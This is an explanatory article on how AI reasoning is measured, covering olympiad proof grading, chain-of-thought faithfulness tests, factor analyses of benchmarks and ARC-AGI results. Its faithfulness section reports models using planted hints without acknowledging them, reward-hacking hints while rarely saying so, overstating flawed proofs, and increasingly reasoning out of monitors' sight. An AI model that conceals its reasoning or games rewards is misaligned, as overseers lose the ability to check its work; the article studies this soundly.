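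The most common fault was flawed logic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed that something held in one case and then treated it as true in every case. OpenAI's o3-mini often skipped essential steps by labeling them "trivial". When Gemini 2.5 Pro could not solve a problem, it cited theorems that the judges could not find anywhere. Models also generalized from a few small numbers without proof, which works well on tests where only the answer counts. Their algebra and arithmetic were generally good.

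One mistake looks like a direct result of training on final answers. Problem 5 asks for all the whole numbers that satisfy a condition, and the answer is every even number. QwQ, a model from Alibaba, worked this out but then added an answer box, which the problem didn't have, and put only the number 2 in it. It probably added the box because its training had rewarded boxed answers.

Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their solutions as correct. The researchers note only two exceptions, both attempts by o3.

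The AI judges weren't much help either. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 marks, while human graders gave them 0.9. o4-mini's marks were closer to the human graders' but favoured OpenAI's models.

The human marks have weaknesses too. The judges did not know which models had written most of the early proofs. Petrov and colleagues later added five models, including the four highest scorers, and the proofs from these models were not fully anonymous. Of those four, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public. With only six problems, the results separate the top four from most of the others but don't rank the models within either group.

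### Olympiad gold and then full marks

Balunovic and colleagues found that the best public models still scored under 40% on the proof problems in the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which uses the same format and marks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little about progress. Both systems solved the same five problems, which were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything AI had managed. This is a fair point about the hardest problems the models could solve. But the public models had failed to write good proofs for most of the IMO problems, so the experimental ones must at least have been much more reliable.

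The IMO's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its proofs. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google's proofs were clear if sometimes wordy, and OpenAI's resembled an unpractised talk by someone who keeps muttering reassurances. Style can affect the marking. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that a clean, standard proof is quick to grade, but with a messy one the graders have to decide how serious each gap is and how many marks to deduct.

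Google had also given its model extra thinking time, a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints. Human contestants prepare with past solutions too, although they can't bring them into the exam. General hints are less of a concern than specific ones. The coordinator points out in the post that a few words in the prompt could make a problem much easier, for example by giving part of the answer.

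A year later, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

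After the contestants had sat the exam, the companies received the problems and had to submit solutions by a deadline. RedNote said the rules banned human help and the organisers graded its model's proofs. These are good conditions for testing reasoning because the problems were new and people outside the company checked the steps.

The 2026 evidence for OpenAI and Anthropic comes from a test outside the official grading. InternetUA reports that Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and said that all four scored 42. The test included no Google model, so Gemini's 35 points in 2025 remain the better evidence about Google. Scores have still clearly risen, from 30% for the best model on an olympiad paper in spring 2025 to full marks for several models in July 2026. The poor proofs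 of early 2025 therefore did not show a permanent limit on what language models can do.

### Human graders and proof checkers

A model can also write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step against the rules of logic. Petrov and colleagues chose human graders because people can read ordinary mathematical writing and give marks for partial progress. They consider proof checkers too harsh because one small slip may cause a mostly correct proof to be rejected.

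Human grading is slow. Eleven models made four attempts at each of six problems, producing 264 proofs, and each of the four judges marked 132 of them. People also miss gaps, especially in long or confusing arguments. Length doesn't make a proof checker less reliable, so its result is much better evidence than human grading for proofs too long for anyone to read closely, such as some of the AI-written proofs of open problems in 2026.

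The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because a model could prove something slightly different and easier. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so a person who knows the subject can manage this.

Neither method reveals how the model found its proof. The model might have found the key idea at once or after a thousand failed attempts, and the finished proof could be identical. This doesn't matter if a reader only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does if they treat a chain of thought as a record of how the model got its answer.

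### Planted hints

A person can't tell from a derivation alone whether it produced the answer. Researchers therefore introduce something that should influence the answer and see whether the written steps mention it. Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using questions from MMLU and GPQA. The basic procedure, which later researchers copied, is:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B.
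2. Ask the question again with a hint that the answer is D.
3. If the model switches to D, count it as having used the hint.
4. Check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not necessarily honest. In another experiment, models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

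Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but none from Anthropic or Google. The models answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. Five of the kinds were text, and all pointed to a wrong answer.

| Hint | Switched to the hinted answer | Acknowledged the hint when they switched |
|---|---|---|
| Someone took the answer from the key without permission | 54% | 79.4% |
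| The automatic grader expects this answer | 47% | 77.7% |
| A tag in the question gives the answer | 26% | 69.9% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 34% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 11% | 35.5% |

Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where they switched. Rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with gpt-oss-120b at 84.9%. Model size made little difference, but newer models acknowledged the hint more often in both families where Young tested two generations. DeepSeek's rate rose from 74.8% to 89.9%, and Alibaba's from 56.3% to 68.3%.

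These percentages depend heavily on how the test is run. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's study. Young says the likely reasons are that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the new judge, Claude Sonnet 4, accepted a wider range of statements as an acknowledgement. A different automatic method put the overall rate at 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and the rate for one Alibaba model at 98.9% instead of 68.3%.

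The low figure for hints about an earlier conversation may also be partly an artefact. Models sometimes change their answers at random, and a few will land on the hinted option by chance. The hint didn't influence those answers, so the models have no influence to acknowledge, but the test still counts them as unfaithful. The sixth kind of hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and models switched to it 186 times. If the same number of the 650 switches in the table's last row were chance, the models would have acknowledged about half of the switches the hint caused, instead of 35.5%. The correction would barely change the figures for hints that often changed the models' answers.

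Even by the most generous figures, models fail to acknowledge many hints. A chain of thought is therefore better for detecting a shortcut than for ruling one out. GPT-5.2's remark about Django's version history gave OpenAI good evidence that the model knew that history, but the absence of such a remark would not have shown that it didn't.

Readers who see only the final answer are less likely to learn that the model was given a hint. In a rougher check that searched for keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Developers often publish only a summary of the chain of thought, or nothing, so outsiders may be judging a model by the less revealing text.

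Planted hints are artificial, and a model might disclose ordinary influences more often. Arcuschin and colleagues instead looked for contradictions in answers to normal questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when the rivers are swapped, and give a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. Reasoning models did this less than ordinary models, but still did it sometimes.

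An older method is to alter the chain of thought. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers cut the steps short or inserted mistakes, and models could still reach the right answer. This may mean that the models did not use the written steps to reach the answer, but a model that corrected an inserted mistake without saying so would produce the same result.

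### How Claude added 36 and 59

All these tests use what a model wrote as evidence of what happened inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) instead looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, by identifying patterns of activity that correspond to concepts and following how they affect one another.

When Claude added 36 and 59 without writing steps, it ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. If the estimate puts the sum between, say, 88 and 97, and 6 + 9 ends in 5, the answer has to be 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, where you add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry the 1.

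Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. Other models also seem to have found unfamiliar methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as positions on a helix and add by combining those positions.

Claude used a sound method but described it wrongly. It also gave the explanation after the answer, so this case is weaker evidence about steps that a model writes while it is still working. Anthropic studied some of those steps too. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that it computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as it had written. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When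 they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to that answer.

The method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so finding no trace of a calculation doesn't prove that there was none. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words also took a few hours of human effort. A long chain of thought has thousands of words, so nobody could check a whole benchmark this way in 2025.

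### Reasoning without visible steps

The same research also produced good evidence that a model can reason without writing anything down. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". The researchers found that it first activated the concept of Texas and then the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the answer. When they replaced the concept of Texas with California inside the model, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This shows that the hidden step helped to produce the answer, which most tests of written steps cannot show for those steps.

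Problems that link only two facts are very easy, but GPT-4 also scored 83% on the PrOntoQA problems while mostly giving one-word answers. This was an early sign that models could do some deduction without writing out the steps. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The models had also become better at following requests to control what their reasoning shows.

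Written steps are weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model can solve the problem without writing them. A model does only a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it has to spread a hard enough problem over many tokens, and the text is then likely to contain at least some of the real work. If the model can solve the problem silently, it can write almost anything before the answer and still be right. As models become able to solve more problems silently, there are fewer problems on which the written steps must reflect the real work for the answer to be correct.

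### A proposal to score the steps

Nwadike and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a claim about reasoning needs evidence about how the model reached its answers. They sort evidence into levels. At level 0, researchers report only whether answers are correct. At level 1, they also publish the model's steps but don't check them. At level 2, they check the steps and report how many are valid. Almost every score in the three companies' launch tables is at level 0.

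Researchers have proposed two measures of validity. The step validity rate is the share of valid steps in each solution, averaged over all solutions. The verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step is valid. Suppose a model writes two four-step solutions, one with no invalid steps and one with a single invalid step. Its step validity rate is (100% + 75%) / 2 = 87.5%, but its verified solution rate is 50%.

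Researchers measure faithfulness separately, using the intervention faithfulness rate. They alter a step that ought to matter and check whether the answer changes as it should. In the problem about Beth's cookies, they could change "4 × 24 = 96" to "4 × 24 = 80". A model that relies on this line should then divide 80 by 16 and answer 5. The rate is the share of such alterations that have the expected effect, averaged over the problems.

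They also recommend measuring accuracy under several token limits, from low to high, and averaging the results. A model that finds answers in few steps would then score higher than one that needs the highest limit.

The proposed measures would improve on accuracy alone, but they have problems. The step validity rate depends on how many steps a solution is divided into. One mistake gives 75% if there are four steps and 95% if the same argument is split into 20. The verified solution rate avoids this problem, so it is the better headline figure. The intervention faithfulness rate penalises a model that corrects the altered line and answers 6, though most people would call that good reasoning.

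A person or a program also has to judge each step. Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical checks and allow a language model as judge only where no such check exists. Their caution is justified, since the AI judges of the olympiad proofs inflated some marks about twentyfold. Many leading models also have hidden chains of thought, which outsiders can't alter, so only the developers could measure faithfulness in this way.

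Nwadike and colleagues want benchmarks to come with a generator of new problems and a program that checks steps. PrOntoQA already comes close. Under their proposal, a benchmark that can't support such checks would count as a test of task performance rather than strong evidence of reasoning. That would apply to most multiple-choice tests of expert knowledge, including many of the tests that companies now report as measures of reasoning.

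### People misreport their reasons too

One objection is that people would also fail a test of faithfulness, and we don't conclude from this that they can't reason. In an experiment the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none of them mentioned its position.

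The objection is right that an unfaithful account doesn't prove a model failed to reason. Claude added 36 and 59 correctly by a sensible method that it then misdescribed, and it got from Dallas to the state capital, Austin, without giving any account of its steps. Nwadike and colleagues make a similar distinction using the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could still reason after he lost the ability to speak, though other people lost access to his reasoning.

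They also think critics give too much weight to planted hints. A model may leave a hint out of its chain of thought and still depend on the steps it wrote, if the hint influenced those steps. Its account is then incomplete but not invented. They would measure faithfulness and try to improve it, rather than require it before examining a model's steps.

People's explanations of their own reasoning are unreliable too, but that doesn't make a chain of thought that looks like reasoning better evidence that a model reasons. Psychologists responded to that unreliability by trusting people's explanations less and testing their behaviour more. Hawking found ways to communicate his work, so his colleagues could check it rather than guess at his ability.

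How much faithfulness matters depends on what a person wants to conclude. Anyone can check an olympiad proof without knowing how its author found it, so a valid proof of a new problem is good evidence of ability even if the model's account of how it found the proof is false. A correct multiple-choice answer is weaker evidence because the model may have taken it from a hint and then written a flawless derivation. If so, the mark is no better evidence of the model's reasoning than the copied 1/4 is of the pupil's arithmetic.

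## Testing whether different benchmarks measure one ability

Even a flawless proof is evidence about only one problem. If models have a general ability to reason, their scores on different reasoning tests should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with their scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Researchers usually measure agreement by the correlation between two sets of scores, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

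In this invented example, 40 models take two mathematics tests and a coding test:

| | Mathematics A | Mathematics B | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics A | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics B | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Coding | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1 |

The two mathematics tests correlate at 0.90, but the coding test predicts a model's mathematics score almost as well, with a correlation only 0.02 lower. That difference could easily be chance, because with 40 models a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.95. The table therefore gives no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. If mathematics and coding correlated at only 0.40, the mathematics tests would clearly share something that the coding test lacked.

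Epoch AI has calculated the correlations between real benchmarks' rankings of models. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. Real benchmarks therefore separate abilities only slightly better than the invented ones do.

The wide range of models raises these correlations. One of the tests covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank the newer model above the older one. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 16 because both increase with age. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, too few for a reliable correlation.

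### Hidden abilities plus error

A latent factor model explains the correlations between tests by a small number of hidden abilities, or factors. For one AI model's scores, the equation is:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of scores, f is the list of hidden abilities, L contains the weight of each ability on each test, and e is the list of errors. Each score is a weighted sum of the abilities plus that test's error.

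Suppose a test of word problems has a weight of 0.8 on reasoning and 0.1 on knowledge. A model that is two units above average in reasoning and one unit above in knowledge should score 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 units above average. If it scores only 1.5 units above average, the error is −0.2, perhaps because the test required an unusual answer format.

Researchers see only the scores, so they look for the weights that best reproduce the correlations between tests across many models. In the invented table, one ability with a weight of 0.94 on all three tests would almost reproduce them, since it predicts a correlation of 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.88 for every pair. A special mathematical ability would explain only the remaining 0.02.

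Studies of real models disagree about how many factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, describes two such studies. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and started by dividing the tests among the human abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben recommends for testing AI. They could not get an acceptable fit this way and ended up with two factors, one of which affected every test and explained about 66% of the variation in scores.

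That is a setback for Freiesleben's approach, but *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to test collections that don't cover enough of what intelligence involves. Psychologists took decades to assemble a broad enough collection for people, and AI models may need a different one.

### Separating ability from size

Kearns suspected that the large factors in both studies partly measured the models' size. Larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, in regular patterns called scaling laws. If a factor analysis doesn't include size, the effect of size on every test can look like an ability. In Burnell's study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

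To test this, Kearns used results for 4,395 models with downloadable weights from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran the same benchmarks on every model submitted. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Kearns analysed 19 tasks from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks included detecting sarcasm, interpreting dates and keeping track of shuffled objects.

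The average rank correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between the tasks, but most of it remains.

An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Model size explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor, and Kearns concluded that the factor was a proxy for size. That conclusion seems too strong, since more than half of the differences had some other source.

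In work on scaling laws, Ruan and colleagues condensed each model's benchmark scores into three weighted sums, treated these as the model's abilities, and used them to predict performance on harder tasks. Their method has no error term, so if one test has confusing instructions, the points that models lose because of them count as a lack of ability. This can make predictions less accurate for tests with clear instructions.

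Kearns combined the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model". In it, a language model's size influences its hidden abilities, which produce its scores, with a separate error for each test. As ability rises, scores follow an S-shaped curve that levels off near the guessing rate at the bottom and near 100% at the top.

In the combined model, three smaller factors replaced the dominant one and accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The smallest of these is the study's closest match to a separate reasoning ability. It mattered most for tasks with several steps, such as tracking shuffled objects, and appeared mostly in the largest models.

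Kearns says that including size showed the dominant factor to be an illusion. But the results suggest that most of the change came from the S-shaped curve, because a version with the curve but without size also produced three main factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Including size did improve the standard measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity.

Kearns also tested how well each method predicted held-out scores. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns used each method to estimate the models' abilities from the other 18 tasks. Kearns then fitted the relationship between those abilities and the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining task, and used it to predict the highest 20%.

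| Method | Average squared error on the unseen scores |
|---|---|
| Kearns's combined model | 1.16 |
| Ruan and colleagues' method | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The combined model did better than Ruan's method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of the average improvement came from a single task. Both methods were far better than size alone, so a model's results on other tests contain a lot of information about its ability that its size doesn't.

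These findings may not carry over to the models in launch announcements. The leaderboard included no closed GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and their developers generally don't publish model sizes, so outsiders can't correct for size in the same way. The leaderboard also took the option a model rated most probable as its answer, without letting it write a chain of thought, so the study can't show how the abilities of reasoning models are organised.

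### One scale for models that took different tests

To compare models that took different tests, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together. Their equation is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on the test rise with ability. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

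Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 1, a hard test has a difficulty of 2, and α is 2 for both. A model with an ability of 1.5 should score 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Another model has taken only the hard test and scored 50%, so its ability is 2. The equation predicts that it would score 88% on the easy test. This works only if enough models have taken both tests to show how much harder one is than the other.

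Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. They fitted each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. That is impressive for a method that describes each model by one number, although the wide range of the models' release dates contributed to the result.

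The method can give too much weight to overlapping tests, such as GSM8K and its translation, MGSM, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. The researchers also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models had yet done well on them. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of its authors, but the code is public.

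### The three families on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. The table shows the highest-scoring model that each company had released by each date, with 90% intervals in brackets. It uses Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026.

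| By the end of | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | GPT-4: 126 (121–130) | Claude Instant: 121 (115–124) | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 117 (111–120) |
| December 2024 | o1: 143 (141–144) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 134 (130–139) | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 135 (124–137) |
| June 2025 | o3-pro: 148 (146–151) | Claude Opus 4: 143 (141–144) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 146 (144–148) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro: 155 (153–157) | Claude Opus 4.5: 150 (148–153) | Gemini 3 Pro: 153 (151–155) |
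| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 162 (159–165) | Claude Fable 5: 162 (159–166) | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 157 (155–160) |

OpenAI's lead was clearest at the end of 2024, when it had a reasoning model and the best Claude and Gemini models were not yet reasoning models. Its lead over Anthropic was brief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an extended reasoning mode, scored 142 in February 2025. By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were too close to separate, and Google was about five points behind.

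Small differences between models can reverse when Epoch AI adds data and recalculates the index. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of the standard GPT-5.2 in an earlier Epoch AI analysis, but a quarter of a point behind it in the September 2026 data.

Epoch AI also found that the highest score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year among earlier ones. This fits the view that reasoning models sped up progress, but the timing is uncertain. The earlier analysis put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1. Ho and colleagues found a change at about the same time, but when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

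The comparison of rates also assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the statistical model sets the size of the intervals, as it does for IQ, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 160. The post also accurately describes the index as measuring a tendency to get high scores across benchmarks, which is narrower than the name "Capabilities Index" suggests.

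### How Claude differs from the others

A single number can't show that one company's models are better at coding and another's at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looked for such differences with principal component analysis, the same kind of method Ruan and colleagues used. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then finds further sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that capture the remaining variation.

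The largest component captured about half of the variation. All the main benchmarks had positive weights on it, so a model that scored high on this component tended to do well on all of them. The next component, which Epoch AI called "Claudiness", separated models that were good at using computers and completing long tasks from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

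The component was only borderline significant. Many scores were also missing, and the analysis filled them in using the five most similar models. Those models may often have come from the same company as the model with the missing score, which could have exaggerated the similarity between a company's models.

Other evidence makes the pattern more credible. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its general ability on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse.

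In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* compared the general index with versions based only on mathematics or software tests. Claude had kept its advantage in software through most generations, but its weakness in mathematics may have been disappearing. The mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores. A month later, Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 on the hardest FrontierMath problems, so the 2025 pattern may no longer hold.

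### Do gains carry over from one test to another?

The correlations help reconcile two claims in Deveci and Ataman's paper. They report that a model that improves on one benchmark generally improves on others of the same type, and they suggest that such benchmarks measure overlapping aspects of reasoning. But they later conclude that gains are "often specific to individual benchmarks", because scores frequently drop on new, harder tests.

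The drop is weak evidence for that conclusion. In the two-test example, a model whose ability stayed the same scored 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. A score much higher on one test than expected from the model's other results would be better evidence of a gain specific to that test.

The statistics support Epoch AI's earlier observation that scores rise together. Scores correlate even across its different categories of reasoning, with a median correlation of 0.68. A single ability score can predict results on many benchmarks, which it could not do if most gains were specific to individual tests.

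Some gains are specific to one benchmark and add to the shared ones, such as the extra points that some models got on GSM8K and AIME 2024 compared with newer problems. A shared trend can hide these gains, because two tests can rank models almost identically even if one overstates nearly every model's score by 10 points. High correlations therefore don't rule out contamination, especially if it affects most models.

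### What the common factor might be

High correlations show that scores rise together, but they don't explain why. The most hopeful explanation is that models have a general reasoning ability that helps them with mathematics, coding and science. Kearns's results suggest that model size could also explain the correlations, at least among open models. Both explanations can be true. Larger models may score higher because they reason better, just as older children do on reasoning tests, so a link between size and scores doesn't mean that the benchmarks only measure size.

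Shared training methods could produce the same correlations without any general ability. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, "deep" and "contingent", that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the contingent case, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do everything.

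Claude's unusual profile is some evidence for the contingent case. Anthropic concentrated on coding and long tasks, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence, and it is weaker now that the mathematics gap has narrowed. It thinks developers' spending on training tasks for particular industries may be stronger evidence, since they would have less need for such tasks if one ability carried over to everything. However, training on those tasks might also improve other skills.

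A developer could test this more directly by training a model further on coding alone and checking whether its mathematics and science scores rose. Outsiders can't run that experiment on the leading models, but Epoch AI suggests they could look for an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and see whether its scores rise with the general factor. However, outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model.

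## Trying models on new puzzles and unsolved research problems

Problems are much more likely to be new to a model if they are puzzles that their designers keep secret or research questions whose answers nobody has published or even found.

### A small ARC-AGI puzzle

In François Chollet's ARC-AGI, a solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and then apply it. Here is an invented puzzle of the same kind. Each example shows a grid before and after applying the rule. R is a red square, B is a blue square and a dot is an empty square.

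```
Example 1         Example 2         Example 3         Test
. R .   . . .     B . .   B . .     . R .   . . .     R . .   ? ? ?
. . .   . . .     . . R   . . .     . . .   . R .     . . R   ? ? ?
. . B   . R B     . . .   . . R     . B .   . B .     B . .   ? ? ?
```

Example 1 alone suggests that everything falls to the bottom. But the blue square in Example 2 stays at the top, so only red squares fall, and in Example 3 the red square stops when it lands on a blue one. In the test grid, the red square on the left therefore moves down one place and the one on the right falls to the bottom row:

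```
. . .
R . .
B . R
```

The real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns in ten colours, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). A puzzle usually comes with three examples, and the solver has two attempts at the answer. Each puzzle follows a different rule, so remembering an old answer doesn't help. The puzzles require only ideas that children have by about age four, such as what an object is.

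### Three versions and their human scores

Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, has released two more versions of ARC-AGI as models caught up. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with an average score that The Decoder reports for ARC-AGI-2.

| Version | Task | Time a person needs | Human results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from examples | About 30 seconds a puzzle | Two testers scored 97% and 98% |
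| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with several rules or steps combined | About 300 seconds a puzzle | Average of 60%; at least two people solved each puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Play an unfamiliar game without instructions | A few minutes for most games | At least two of ten people finished each game |

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. This means some people solved each puzzle, not that a typical person can solve them all. A game could qualify for ARC-AGI-3 even if eight of the ten people who tried it failed.

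ARC-AGI-3 differs most from the original. In each game, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few keys and a pointer, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The games have several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a score based on how many actions a model takes compared with people. If people typically need *h* actions to finish a level and the model takes *a* actions, its score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above the human standard. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and a run ends if the model uses five times the human number of actions.

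Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 are easy to misread, because a model that finished every level of every game just within the limit would score only about 4%. The human standard is also demanding, because it is the median among only those people who finished the level.

### From o3 to late 2026

For years, larger language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) reported 75.7% for a preview of o3, at about $26 a puzzle. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 a puzzle. People had done the puzzles for about $5 each.

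Chollet concluded that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. In his view, an ordinary language model stores many small procedures and fetches the one that fits the prompt, so it fails when none fits. He suggested that o3 instead assembled a new procedure by searching through many possible chains of thought, though he called this speculation. He did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

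The jump from 5% is good evidence that reasoning models brought something new, but the exact score is harder to interpret. OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also a different model.

The table shows the three model families' scores on the later versions of ARC-AGI. The early 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-2 come from the company IntuitionLabs, and the December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). All ARC-AGI-3 scores are for ARC Prize's standard set-up.

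| Test and date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, late 2025 | GPT-5.2: over 50% | Claude Opus 4.5: 37.6% | Gemini 3 Pro: 31% |
| ARC-AGI-2, early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 83.3% | Claude Opus 4.6: 69–75% | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | GPT-5.4: 0.2% | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8% | Claude Opus 5: 30.2% | |
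| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% | | |
| ARC-AGI-3, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% | Claude Fable 5.2: 81.2% | Gemini 4 Argon: 49.8% |

The older versions of ARC-AGI are now nearly saturated. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Costs fell too, but extra points could still be expensive. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.81 a puzzle. The company Poetiq then built a program that makes the model check and revise its answers, which raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 a puzzle, 38 times as much.

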